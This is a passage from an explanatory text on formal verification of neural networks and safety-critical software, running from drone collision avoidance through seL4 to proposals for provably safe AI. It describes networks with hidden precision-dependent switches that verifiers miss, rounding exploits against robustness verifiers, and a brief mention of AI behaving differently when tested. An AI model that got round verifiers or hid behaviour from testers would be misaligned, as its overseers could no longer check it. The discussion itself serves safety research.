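Their method runs backwards in time:

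1. Start from every possible near-collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude.
2. Work out where both aircraft must have been one second earlier, for each advisory the drone might have been following.
3. Run the network on those earlier positions, and discard any in which it would have given different advice.
4. Repeat until no positions are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range at which the software starts to act.

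If the search gets back beyond that range, it has found an encounter that starts safely and ends in a near-collision. To keep the number of positions finite, Bak and Tran rounded the network's inputs to a grid, at first in steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The checker then only has to run the network, without reasoning about its weights, so the size of the network hardly matters. A proof therefore applies to a version of the software that rounds its inputs in the same way.

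The attempt failed within a minute. The search found near-collisions in the rounded version, and replaying those encounters with the original networks also produced near-collisions. In one, a fast intruder came into range and the software immediately ordered a turn, but the slow drone still could not get out of the way. In another, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the software turned it back into that path. In a third, which lasted 159 seconds, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the end. The direction to the intruder had just passed from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean directly behind the drone, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

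These were computer simulations of an early prototype, and near-collisions were rare. When Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude, an average of 17 ended in near-collisions. When the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other, the rate fell to about one in 21 million. The networks also did not cause every failure. The slow drone might have escaped if the software had been designed to act at a greater distance.

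The failure of the drone that turned back is harder to excuse, because the drone would have been safe without the software. Designers usually judge collision-avoidance systems by how much they reduce the total number of near-collisions in simulation, as in the comparison of TCAS versions. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

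With the drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the version with rounded inputs was proved safe against every allowed intruder, at any intruder speed up to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. But it applies to only part of the range. Its minimum drone speed, about 1,100 kilometres an hour, is faster than an airliner cruises, and the original networks failed again at 964 feet per second.

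The prototype therefore counts as "partly checked". Reluplex's proofs are consistent with Bak and Tran's near-collisions because none of the ten properties guaranteed that the drone would avoid the intruder.

### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Most proofs about networks treat the weights and sums as exact real numbers, while computers round. In double precision, the usual 64-bit format, a number has 53 significant binary digits. Around 10^17 the representable numbers are 16 apart, so 10^17 + 1 rounds back to 10^17. The order of a sum then affects the answer:

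(10^17 + 1) − 10^17 = 0

(10^17 − 10^17) + 1 = 1

Computers usually round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. A neural network adds long lists of numbers, and processors often add different parts of a list at the same time. The order can depend on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the computer is handling at once. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines, and a proof about the network may not apply to either.

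Rounding can also affect the verifier. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error got too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the gap could be exploited. They used small networks that classify handwritten digits and photographs, and a verifier designed to prove *robustness*, meaning that no small change to a given image alters the network's answer. They darkened an image until the verifier only just accepted it as robust, used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer, and then adjusted the pixels by less than a millionth until rounding error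 changed the answer.

They tried this on 64 images with five ways of doing the same calculation, and it worked in 82 of the 320 cases. It worked in 32 of the 64 cases that used the method with the largest rounding errors, a fast shortcut for graphics processors. These images were at the edge of what the verifier would accept, so rounding alone poses little danger to an ordinary image with some margin. The obvious fix is to prove robustness for slightly larger changes than needed. Jia and Rinard object that nobody has shown how much larger the changes should be, and that a network's designer can make the rounding error arbitrarily large.

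Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) explored that last possibility in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They added a few units to a digit classifier that compute a sum like the one above, with 2^24 or 2^53 in place of 10^17. The result depends on whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, or on the order in which it adds, and the rest of the network behaves differently depending on that result. One of their networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another scored 0.11% when a graphics processor handled the images one at a time and 98.11% when it handled ten at a time.

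They then gave such networks to eight well-known verifiers to see which would notice the hidden behaviour.

| What the switch responds to | Did it trip in any setting they tried? | Verifiers that noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the numbers | Yes | 0 of 8 |
| Order of addition, easy version | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| Order of addition, harder version | Yes | 4 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | No | 0 of 8 |

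No network will acquire a switch like this by accident, so the result matters most to someone who accepts a network from a stranger because a verifier has approved it. But it also shows that the number format and the order of addition belong to the trusted base. Szász and colleagues found that one common method, carrying limits through the network, is reliable if the deployed network always adds in the same known order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and signals to coarse steps, so that rounding the output to the nearest step removes the errors. Both approaches restrict how builders can run the network, which usually makes it slower.

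### What the tools can handle in 2026

Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams submitted tools, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. It works much like the proof by hand, carrying limits through the network and splitting cases where the limits are too loose, but it runs on a graphics processor and computes tighter limits.

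The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code.

The networks vary enormously in size. (A *parameter* is a weight or another number set by training.)

| Network | Parameters | What a tool has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a small region gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten properties from 2017 |
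| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to one brightness level in 255 |
| Generator of road scenes, with a checker | 500,000–68 million | The vehicle in the picture appears at about the requested distance |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same after small changes to anything from one pixel value to all 150,528 |

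The ACAS Xu properties took Reluplex days to check, and each now has a time limit of 116 seconds. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a property is to verify. If only one pixel of a photograph may change, most of VGG-16's units stay on or stay off, so the verifier doesn't have to consider both cases for them. Reluplex ran out of time on an ACAS Xu property that covers every direction, distance and speed in the system's range, even though the network is ten thousand times smaller than VGG-16.

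The best tools can also fail on networks trained specifically to be provable. The organisers included problems drawn from six such image classifiers. α,β-CROWN had earlier run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 robustness questions about them and left 5% undecided, with 14% undecided for the worst of the six. Stronger guarantees also came with lower accuracy. One network trained to withstand changes of two brightness levels classified 84% of its test photographs correctly, and the tool could certify 66%. A network of the same design trained for eight levels classified 57% correctly, and the tool could certify 35%.

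The tools make mistakes too, so the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN had one. Nobody knows the right answer to most problems in advance, so a wrongly reported proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. The organisers therefore include some problems with planted counterexamples.

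Rounding has also affected the competition rules. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so two tools could both be right when one proved a property and the other refuted it. In 2026, a counterexample counted against a rival's proof only if it satisfied the original conditions exactly on a fixed version of the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because that software also rounds.

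Large language models are far larger than these networks. They are transformers, like the two small vision networks in the table, but the designers of those two kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as the larger of the two, and many later models are bigger. To scale up verification, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) borrows methods that developers use to spread the training of huge models over many processors. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, aim to analyze transformers more precisely. For now, according to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), the verification of language models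 relies mainly on probing and testing. That paper proposes a statistical test of whether two models produce the same distribution of outputs, within a tolerance. Such a test might reveal that somebody had altered a model, but it would not prove that either version was safe.

Even with faster tools, engineers would still need a precise property to prove. "Every pixel changes by at most one level" defines a set of inputs exactly, but no one has a formula for "every way of asking for help with a poison". A language model also has the closed-loop problem, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input.

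The two sentence classifiers in the competition show the current limits of proofs about language. One has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns the question and a set of automatically generated rewordings into points, each with 30 coordinates, and the researchers draw the smallest box that contains them all. The tool then proves that the classifier, which has 128 ReLUs, gives the right label everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model, and a rewording that is not in the set may fall outside the box.

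## How often verified software fails

Verified software can fail, and its faults tend to be in particular places. Its failure rate cannot be calculated from a collection of failures alone, because that also requires a count of the systems that worked, which nobody keeps.

### What a list of failures leaves out

A list of accidents cannot show whether verified programs fail more often than unverified ones without a *denominator*, the number of programs in use or the hours they ran. Suppose, as an invented example, that five verified programs and fifty unverified ones caused accidents. If 100 verified and 10,000 unverified programs were in use, 5% of the verified programs failed, compared with 0.5% of the unverified ones. If 1,000 of each were in use, the percentages are reversed.

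Investigators publish reports on failures, such as an aircraft diving without warning, but nobody publishes a report on a flight control computer that works for thirty years, and manufacturers keep their own fault records private. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, had rare access to such records for two NASA spacecraft. She found 87 safety-related software errors for Voyager and 122 for Galileo. Engineers had caught all 209 before the software went into use, so a record of in-flight failures would include none of them.

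Even if failure rates were known for both verified and unverified software, comparing them could mislead. Engineers usually reserve verification for software whose failure could kill someone, so verified software may do a harder job than the average program, and investigators will examine its failures more closely. It also tends to get more money, more testing and more experienced staff, any of which could explain a better record. The most informative comparisons are therefore between versions of the same system, or nearly the same one, with and without the proof.

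Reported successes are a biased sample too. Companies that sell proof tools advertise the projects that went well, and teams that give up on a proof seldom write a paper about it.

### Fifty-five aerospace incidents

Systematic counts of software failures are rare. Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, presented one at a workshop in March 2024 and remarked that very little literature describes software errors in real-time avionics. Her count covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. Prokop explains in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* that two NASA teams spent two years collecting every case they could document in which software behaved unexpectedly and, in hindsight, could have been written differently. Spacecraft account for 31 cases, launch vehicles and aircraft for eight each, and missiles for two. The other six are well-known medical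 and commercial failures, such as Facebook's 2021 outage.

| Question | Share of the 55 incidents |
|---|---|
| Did the software produce wrong output, or just stop? | Wrong output 85%, stopped 15% |
| Where did the error start? | Code or logic 58%, stored data 16%, sensor input 15%, commands 11% |
| Could extra code have prevented it? | Yes in 40% |
| Was it a traditional programming error? | Yes in 18% |
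| Was it something nobody could reasonably have known? | Yes in 16% |
| Would restarting the computer have helped? | Yes in 7% |

The abstract attributes 16% of incidents to programming errors, and the results section 18%. The table of incidents supports the higher figure, since it marks ten of the 55 as programming errors. Those ten include Ariane 5's overflow and Mars Pathfinder's priority inversion, but none of the aircraft incidents. That agrees with Rushby's view that programming errors rarely survive aircraft certification, although several of the aircraft were military and the sample is tiny.

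None of the 55 came from a compiler, programming language, development tool or operating system. If that holds more widely, a faulty compiler or proof checker endangers a spacecraft much less than a missing requirement does. However, Pathfinder's fault depended on an operating-system option that the supplier had left off, so another analyst might have counted it differently.

Prokop acknowledges that several of the categories are subjective, and at least one entry is hard to accept. The table marks the 737 MAX crashes as something nobody could reasonably have known, although Boeing had listed unwanted MCAS activation as a hazard and misjudged how pilots would respond. The list also omits Remote Agent's deadlock, the Malaysia Airlines upset near Perth and the collision over Überlingen.

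The study has two larger gaps that keep it from showing how often verified software fails: it does not count successful missions, and it does not record how the software was checked. It can therefore show what share of known failures had a certain kind of cause, but not how likely a given spacecraft is to fail or whether a proof would change that likelihood.

Proof could probably prevent more than the 18% of failures in Prokop's narrow category, because it can also expose errors outside that category. The table classes the mix-up of metric and imperial units that destroyed Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 as a data error, but a check against a specification that stated the units could have caught it. The 40% of incidents in which code was missing are harder to prevent by proof, because someone first has to realise that the specification should have required that code.

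### Three billion hours without a failure

If past failures can't provide a rate, measuring one by running the software is impractical for catastrophic failures. Regulators limit these to one in a billion flight hours, so the test would take far too long.

Suppose the software fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is then

e^(−λT)

A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ has to run the software for so long that, if the rate were 10⁻⁹ or worse, a clean run would have at most a 5% chance. So

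e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

To show with 95% confidence that software fails less than once in a billion hours on average, one computer would have to run it under realistic conditions for about 342,000 years without a failure. Ten thousand computers running side by side would need 34 years. If engineers changed the software in the meantime, strictly speaking they would have to start again. Rushby gives a smaller figure of 114,000 years, which is one billion hours. But software that fails once in a billion hours on average has a 37% chance of running that long without failing, so that test would give only 63% confidence.

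In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined three possible ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

The first is to test faster than real time, which works for a system that rarely has to act. If a program handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, a tester can expect to reach the required level in about 16 months. But a flight control program handles ten or more inputs every second and uses most of its computer's capacity, so its tests can't run much faster than real time.

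The second method is to predict reliability from how the software improves during testing. Testers find bugs, programmers fix them, and a statistical model estimates how reliable the program will be after further repairs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. They extended the trend until the chance of failure reached one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. To reach that level, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last one alone would take an average of 340,000 years to appear.

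The third is redundancy. Three teams write the same program, and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is about

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹²

Testers can multiply the measured failure rates of two programs to estimate a joint failure rate too low to measure directly, but only if the programs fail independently. People who solve the same problem find the same parts of it hard. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and their failures coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent. The A330 on Qantas flight 72 had a worse version of this problem, because both of its teams worked from the same faulty specification.

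Testing can't show whether extremely reliable versions fail independently either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably still see no joint failure, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

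Statistical testing is still useful. Rushby thinks it can establish failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000 demands, where a *demand* is an occasion when the software has to act. By the same arithmetic as before, that takes about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure. A failure probability that low would suit an emergency shutdown system, which may have to act only a few times in its life. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that because measurement is possible in some cases, a developer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk, though he accepts that measurement will not be practical in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that science can justify only "relatively modest" claims.

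Butler and Finelli concluded that no experiment can show that formal verification achieves a rate of one failure in a billion hours, or that it does better than redundancy at that rate. Advocates of proof tend to overlook this. Anyone choosing between the two methods has to extrapolate or rely on reasoning. A proof is a good reason to choose verification, because it covers the rare inputs that a tester would wait thousands of years to meet, but only if its specification and assumptions are right.

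### Line 14 of the Paris Métro

The best-known success in transport is Line 14 of the Paris Métro, also called METEOR, a driverless line that opened on 15 October 1998. Its safety-critical software counts as "proved".

The software's main job is to prevent collisions. It divides the track into blocks and works out which ones may contain a train, using sensors in the track, optical barriers and the positions that trains report. It then gives each automatic train a point that it must not pass.

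The developers, Matra Transport International, used the *B method*, in which engineers first write an abstract description of what the software must do, then replace it in steps with more detailed versions. Each step produces *proof obligations*, small theorems that together establish that the new version still does what the previous one required. A tool translates the last version into the programming language Ada. *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) reports that about 115,000 lines of B produced 27,800 proof obligations, and that the developers proved them all.

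*Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2007), which appears on the website of the B method's main tool, reports that nobody found a bug after the proofs, in later testing or in service. The software was still at version 1.0 in 2007. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, confirms on behalf of the line's operator that the software had never needed a change since entering service.

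It is doubtful that testing found no bugs after the proofs, though the claim that none appeared in service is well supported up to 2016. The operator, RATP, checked the software separately from Matra, using its own models and more than 5,000 simulator tests. Boulanger and Gallardo, who described that work, report 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, spread over three versions of three programs. The engineers corrected every safety-critical anomaly before the final release. Some anomalies may have been in versions that Matra had not finished proving, or may have come from faults in the specification that the code faithfully reproduced, but Boulanger and Gallardo do not separate these cases.

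The 400 criticisms matter at least as much, because they concerned the specifications, which the proof assumed were correct. People found these problems by studying the documents and building models. They also used a separate tool to check the track data, and found a great many errors. Line 14's record is evidence for proof combined with a very thorough independent review, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

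In *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro*, CLEARSY, which makes the B method's tool, celebrated over 25 years of reliability and wrote that the line's original software "continues to guarantee" safety. But according to Siemens Mobility's *Renewal and extension of line 14 in Paris*, a new train automation system replaced the original and carried its first passengers on 26 February 2024, so the old system's record covers at most 25 years and four months.

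That is about 222,000 hours. With no dangerous failure in that time, the earlier formula gives 95% confidence only that the line's rate is below one dangerous failure in about 74,000 hours. Counting each train's hours separately gives a larger total. *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software*, a later set of slides by Boulanger, gives the fleet as 19 trains. Even if all of them had run day and night, they would have accumulated 4.2 million hours, about one seven-hundredth of the three billion needed. About 25 years without a dangerous failure is therefore compatible with a failure rate hundreds of times the limit for a catastrophic failure in an airliner.

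Line 14 also operates in an easier environment than an aircraft does. Its trains move along a fixed track, platform screen doors separate passengers from the track, and a train can stop when its situation is uncertain.

RATP's other projects provide a better comparison, because engineers there tested software first and proved it afterwards. In the late 1980s, after validation tests had finished on a new train control system for the suburban line A, trials on the track revealed unsafe behaviour. Experts then worked through a proof by hand, found the dangerous bugs and fixed them. Bonvoisin reports no unsafe behaviour in the 26 years that followed. Since 2010 RATP has also used its own tools to prove properties of suppliers' finished software, and each time it has found unsafe bugs that validation had missed.

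This comparison avoids the denominator problem because the same program went through both testing and proof. It shows that proof finds dangerous errors that good testing misses. It doesn't show how many of those errors would have caused an accident, and Bonvoisin gives no counts. RATP also paid to develop the B method's tool and has promoted the method ever since, so it is not a neutral source. Bonvoisin does acknowledge limits, though. He thinks RATP has nearly mastered safety-critical software, while for whole railway systems this is "by far, not the case".

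### The seL4 kernel

The operating-system kernel seL4 comes closer to a natural experiment, because some versions of it have proofs and others don't. For versions with the full set, the proofs show that the code follows its specification. According to the seL4 project, they also show that, without permission, one program cannot change another's data (integrity), interfere with its access to resources (availability) or read its information (confidentiality). These guarantees depend on the permissions being set up correctly. If a designer gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will allow them to use it.

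The developers say that nobody has found a violation of functional correctness in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. In the same period, people found faults in versions without proofs, including the multiprocessor version, and small faults in each kind of unproved code that the verified versions depend on.

The location of those faults supports the claim. They involved start-up code and assumptions about the compiler and the hardware, all of which Klein (2009) had listed as assumptions when presenting the original proof. The same organisation wrote the proved and unproved parts, so differences in skill or care are an unlikely explanation. The comparison would be stronger with faults per thousand lines and hours of use, which the developers do not give.

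"No violations of functional correctness" is also a narrower claim than "no bugs". In *The SeL4 Microkernel*, a Hacker News discussion, one participant pointed to a fix for a fault in which the kernel overwrote part of a message it had just prepared. Another replied that the kernel had behaved as specified and that the specification was wrong. The developers had to change both the code and the proof. Forum posts are weak evidence, and the participants disagreed over how serious the fault was. But if they described the fault correctly, users had a bug and the official claim is still true, because the code followed its specification.

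seL4's developers acknowledge that their verified kernel can still have bugs. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* answers the question of whether the kernel has zero bugs with "Yes, of course, and no, of course not." Andronick likewise warned seL4's users in a talk, *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, that "verified" does not imply "0 bugs".

### Drones, a helicopter and a team of attackers

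The defence research agency DARPA tested verified software differently, by paying people to break it. Its programme *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems* (HACMS) aimed to build vehicles whose software was functionally correct and satisfied safety and security properties. DARPA began with a small quadcopter and moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

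Draper Laboratory led the attackers, together with a security company and Oxford University. Their contract ran from August 2012 to May 2017. They first attacked each vehicle as it was and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The builders used these findings to decide what to secure and prove, and the attackers tried again at the end of each phase.

Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the attackers' final report, concludes that the builders achieved an "unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack. It also states that vulnerabilities remained at the end of the programme. The attackers had treated some of the original weaknesses as out of scope.

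Popular accounts left out the limits of the verification. The introduction to an interview published by Big Think claims that there is now something hackers can't hack. In the interview itself, the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher says more carefully that *parts* of the software were functionally correct, that the software was free of certain kinds of bugs, and that this made the vehicles much harder to hack. Because only parts of the software were shown to be functionally correct, the vehicles as a whole count as "partly checked".

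HACMS has the great advantage of comparing the same vehicles before and after. But the builders redesigned the software as well as proving parts of it correct, and some of the improvement must have come from the new design and the attackers' advice. The results are also little guide to ordinary failure rates. Dangerous inputs rarely occur by chance, but an attacker can look for one and use it every time, so a flaw that would cause an accident once in a billion hours may be open to attack on the first day.

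### The probability that software is perfect

Neither tests nor service records can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion, yet regulators approve airliners on the understanding that their software achieves it. Rushby tries to explain how this could be reasonable, using an idea he credits to Littlewood and Strigini. He calls a program perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure. Assessors can't be certain that a program is perfect, but they can judge that it probably is, with more confidence the more thoroughly engineers have checked it. One way to picture this probability is as the share of perfect programs among all those that similar teams might have written for the same job, with the same checks.

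The probability of failure on a given demand then splits into two parts:

P(fails) = P(fails if perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails if imperfect) × P(imperfect)

Perfect software never fails, so the first product is zero. If an assessor uses cautious estimates for the rest, the result is an upper bound:

P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(fails if imperfect)

British regulators of nuclear power stations in effect set the probability that protection software is imperfect to 1, and require enough random testing to show that it rarely fails. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If regulators accepted that careful development leaves at most a one-in-ten chance of imperfection, 300 tests would support the same overall claim.

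Aircraft regulators, by contrast, give no credit for manufacturers' enormous amount of testing on complete aircraft, and act as if imperfect software were sure to fail. The required reliability must then come entirely from the first factor, the probability that the software is imperfect. Rushby offers two interpretations of the record, which differ greatly in how much they say the DO-178B guidelines achieve. He treats the bound as if it also applied to failures per hour, which he admits is a simplification.

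| | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per flight hour | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Chance that imperfect software fails in an hour | 1 | 10⁻³ |
| Chance that the software is imperfect | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁴ |

The first reading takes the absence of crashes at face value and implies that fewer than one in a billion such programs is imperfect, which Rushby doubts. The second is based on the incidents. The software involved had flown far less than a billion hours, so he puts the real failure rate at around 10⁻⁷, "or worse". He thinks the testing of whole aircraft could plausibly have brought the second factor down to 10⁻³. Dividing the failure rate by that factor gives 10⁻⁴, so about one program in 10,000 would be imperfect. In his slides, he says "I do not know which" reading is true.

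These figures are educated guesses, and the last is the least certain because it depends on the other two. If testing is ten times as good as Rushby supposes, imperfect software would have to be ten times as common to produce the same failure rate. His estimate also looks too favourable beside the known cases. If regulators had certified 100 types of aircraft, each with ten critical programs, the A330's angle-of-attack rule and the faulty restart in the Boeing 777's air-data unit would make two imperfect programs in 1,000, or twenty times his figure. The total of 1,000 is hypothetical. Counting every version separately would raise the total and lower the share, but including imperfect programs that nobody has noticed yet would raise the share again.

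Both readings also predate the 737 MAX crashes. In deriving the one-in-a-billion limit, Rushby assumed that a whole fleet flies ten million hours in its working life. Two crashes in that time would be one per five million hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The MAX's actual rate was probably higher, because it had flown for less than two years. Boeing had rated an MCAS failure as only "major", so the crashes do not strictly refute a figure for the most critical software. But they invalidate any argument that starts from a record without crashes, and putting a function in too low a category is itself a certification failure.

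The bound does help to show what a proof contributes. Software can be imperfect because the code departs from its specification, because the specification is wrong, or because an assumption about the surroundings is false. The chance of imperfection is at most the sum of these three chances. If, for illustration, these chances are 1%, 2% and 2%, a sound proof of the code removes nearly all of the first and lowers the total from 5% to about 4%. If certification has already made coding errors as rare as Rushby believes, the improvement is smaller, and the main benefit may be getting the same assurance with less work. Bonvoisin estimates that replacing validation tests with proof cut RATP's overall validation effort by about a quarter. Proof can lower the chance of imperfection much more in software that starts with many coding errors, such as the software in the HACMS vehicles.

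Proof could be more useful when applied to a runtime monitor. Butler and Finelli objected to redundancy because the failure probabilities of two programs can't simply be multiplied if the programs might fail together. But Rushby and Littlewood showed that the chance that the main program fails can be multiplied by the chance that its monitor is *imperfect*, because a perfect monitor works however hard the case is. If testing shows that the main program fails in at most one of 10,000 demands, and assessors put the chance of an imperfect monitor at 1%, the pair fails dangerously in at most one of a million. The monitor can be small enough to prove completely, and its specification short enough for several people to argue over line by line. The 1% is still a judgement, because it has to include the chance that they all overlooked the same thing.

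## Proposals to guarantee AI safety by proof

Several AI researchers want to control advanced AI much as a small, fully proved monitor can control a complicated program. Most of their plans leave the AI itself unproved. Instead, the AI or a separate tool must supply a proof about any code or action the AI proposes, and a simple checker blocks anything without a valid proof.

People use the phrase "provably safe AI" for three aims that differ greatly in difficulty. *Secure infrastructure* means proving that computers and networks resist attack, including attack by AI. *Correct output* means proving that a program or plan from an AI meets its specification. *Limited effects*, the most ambitious, means proving that an AI system's actions will not cause a defined harm in the world. Such a proof needs a mathematical description of everything outside the computer that bears on the harm, whereas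 a proof about a program can deal mostly with the computer itself. That description is Jackson's E on a far larger scale.

### Machines that demand a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the boldest claim, that proof is "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They start from the fact that even the most intelligent system cannot prove a false statement or do something provably impossible. Checking a proof takes little computation, and simple, reliable hardware can do it. They also hold that people can describe physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define which actions are safe. If every dangerous machine required a proof of safety before acting, its owners could rely on the proof without trusting the AI that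 wrote it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about precise description. The rest is hard to dispute, except that the checker itself can be faulty, as the false proofs in Lean showed.

The plan combines *proof-carrying code* with *provably compliant hardware*. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis, comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Provably compliant hardware runs only such code. Tegmark and Omohundro extend this principle to drones, laboratory equipment and factories, each with a secure chip that checks for a proof before the machine acts.

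In one proposal's example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. If the machines involved were provably compliant, the design program would not release a design without a proof that it was harmless to people. The processors would not run an uncertified design program, the DNA synthesiser would not start, and the drones would not take off. The attackers would have to defeat all these checks. But somebody would have to write a specification for each check, and "harmless to people" is much harder to specify than the conditions for a drone to take off.

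Tegmark and Omohundro leave the requirement "don't drive humanity extinct" for later and suggest starting with simpler ones, such as that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. They would protect nuclear weapons and high-risk biological laboratories first, then the processors that run AI and the factories that make them.

Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the powerful programs people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, an AI would learn how to do a task, and other tools would translate what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof. This would avoid the limits on verifying neural networks, but it depends on the translation, which they did not think AI could yet fully do in 2023. They propose that governments require every maker of powerful hardware to build in the checks, much as drug regulators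 require evidence of safety before a sale.

### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more general scheme. Tegmark and Omohundro are among its 17 authors, along with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. The scheme has three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
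- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI's output satisfies the specification according to the world model.

The world model is necessary because the safety of an output depends on the situation in which it is used. Turning a heater to setting 5, for example, could be safe or dangerous depending on what the heater is warming. The AI can remain a black box, since the verifier needs to check only the outputs the AI proposes.

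Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance for very capable AI. Testers may miss a dangerous input that an attacker later finds, and an AI might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. They still want testing used alongside other methods, and they accept that there may be other routes to a guarantee, which is a more modest position than calling proof "the only path".

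They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows a selection of the levels.

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited (3) | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics (4); a specification that holds in every possible world, so no model is needed (5) |
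| Specification (0–7) | None, or the intuitions of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise (3) | Everything that people might want, in every context (7) |
| Verifier (0–10) | None, or improvised tests | Automatic searches for inputs that cause a failure (4–5) | A sound bound on the probability of failure (9); the same with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

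Dalrymple and colleagues consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier is at level 8 or above. At level 8, testers can stop after a limited time and know how much they have left uncovered. But a high score for one component cannot make up for a low score in another. A level 10 proof about an unreliable simulator, for example, shows only how the system behaves in that simulator.

### A tank that must stay below 90 degrees

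In an invented example, an AI controls the heater of a chemical tank whose contents become dangerous above 90°C. Once a minute, the AI proposes a setting u between 0 and 5, the number of degrees the heater will warm the tank during the next minute.

The specification is short. With T as the true temperature, it is

G (T ≤ 90)

The engineers' world model consists of three statements:

- The thermometer is wrong by at most 1 degree.
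- Apart from the heater, nothing warms the tank by more than 1 degree in a minute.
- A cooling valve takes up to a minute to open, and once it is open the temperature only falls.

The plant also has a fallback controller, which can do nothing except turn off the heater and open the valve. Before accepting a setting, the verifier works out how hot the tank could get if the setting ran for a minute and the fallback then had to take over. The true temperature could be 1 degree above the reading. The heater adds u, other sources could add 1 during that minute, and they could add 1 more while the valve opens. The verifier therefore accepts the setting only if

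reading + 1 + u + 1 + 1 ≤ 90, or more simply reading + u ≤ 87

| Reading | Proposed setting | Highest temperature after a minute | Highest if the fallback then takes over | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
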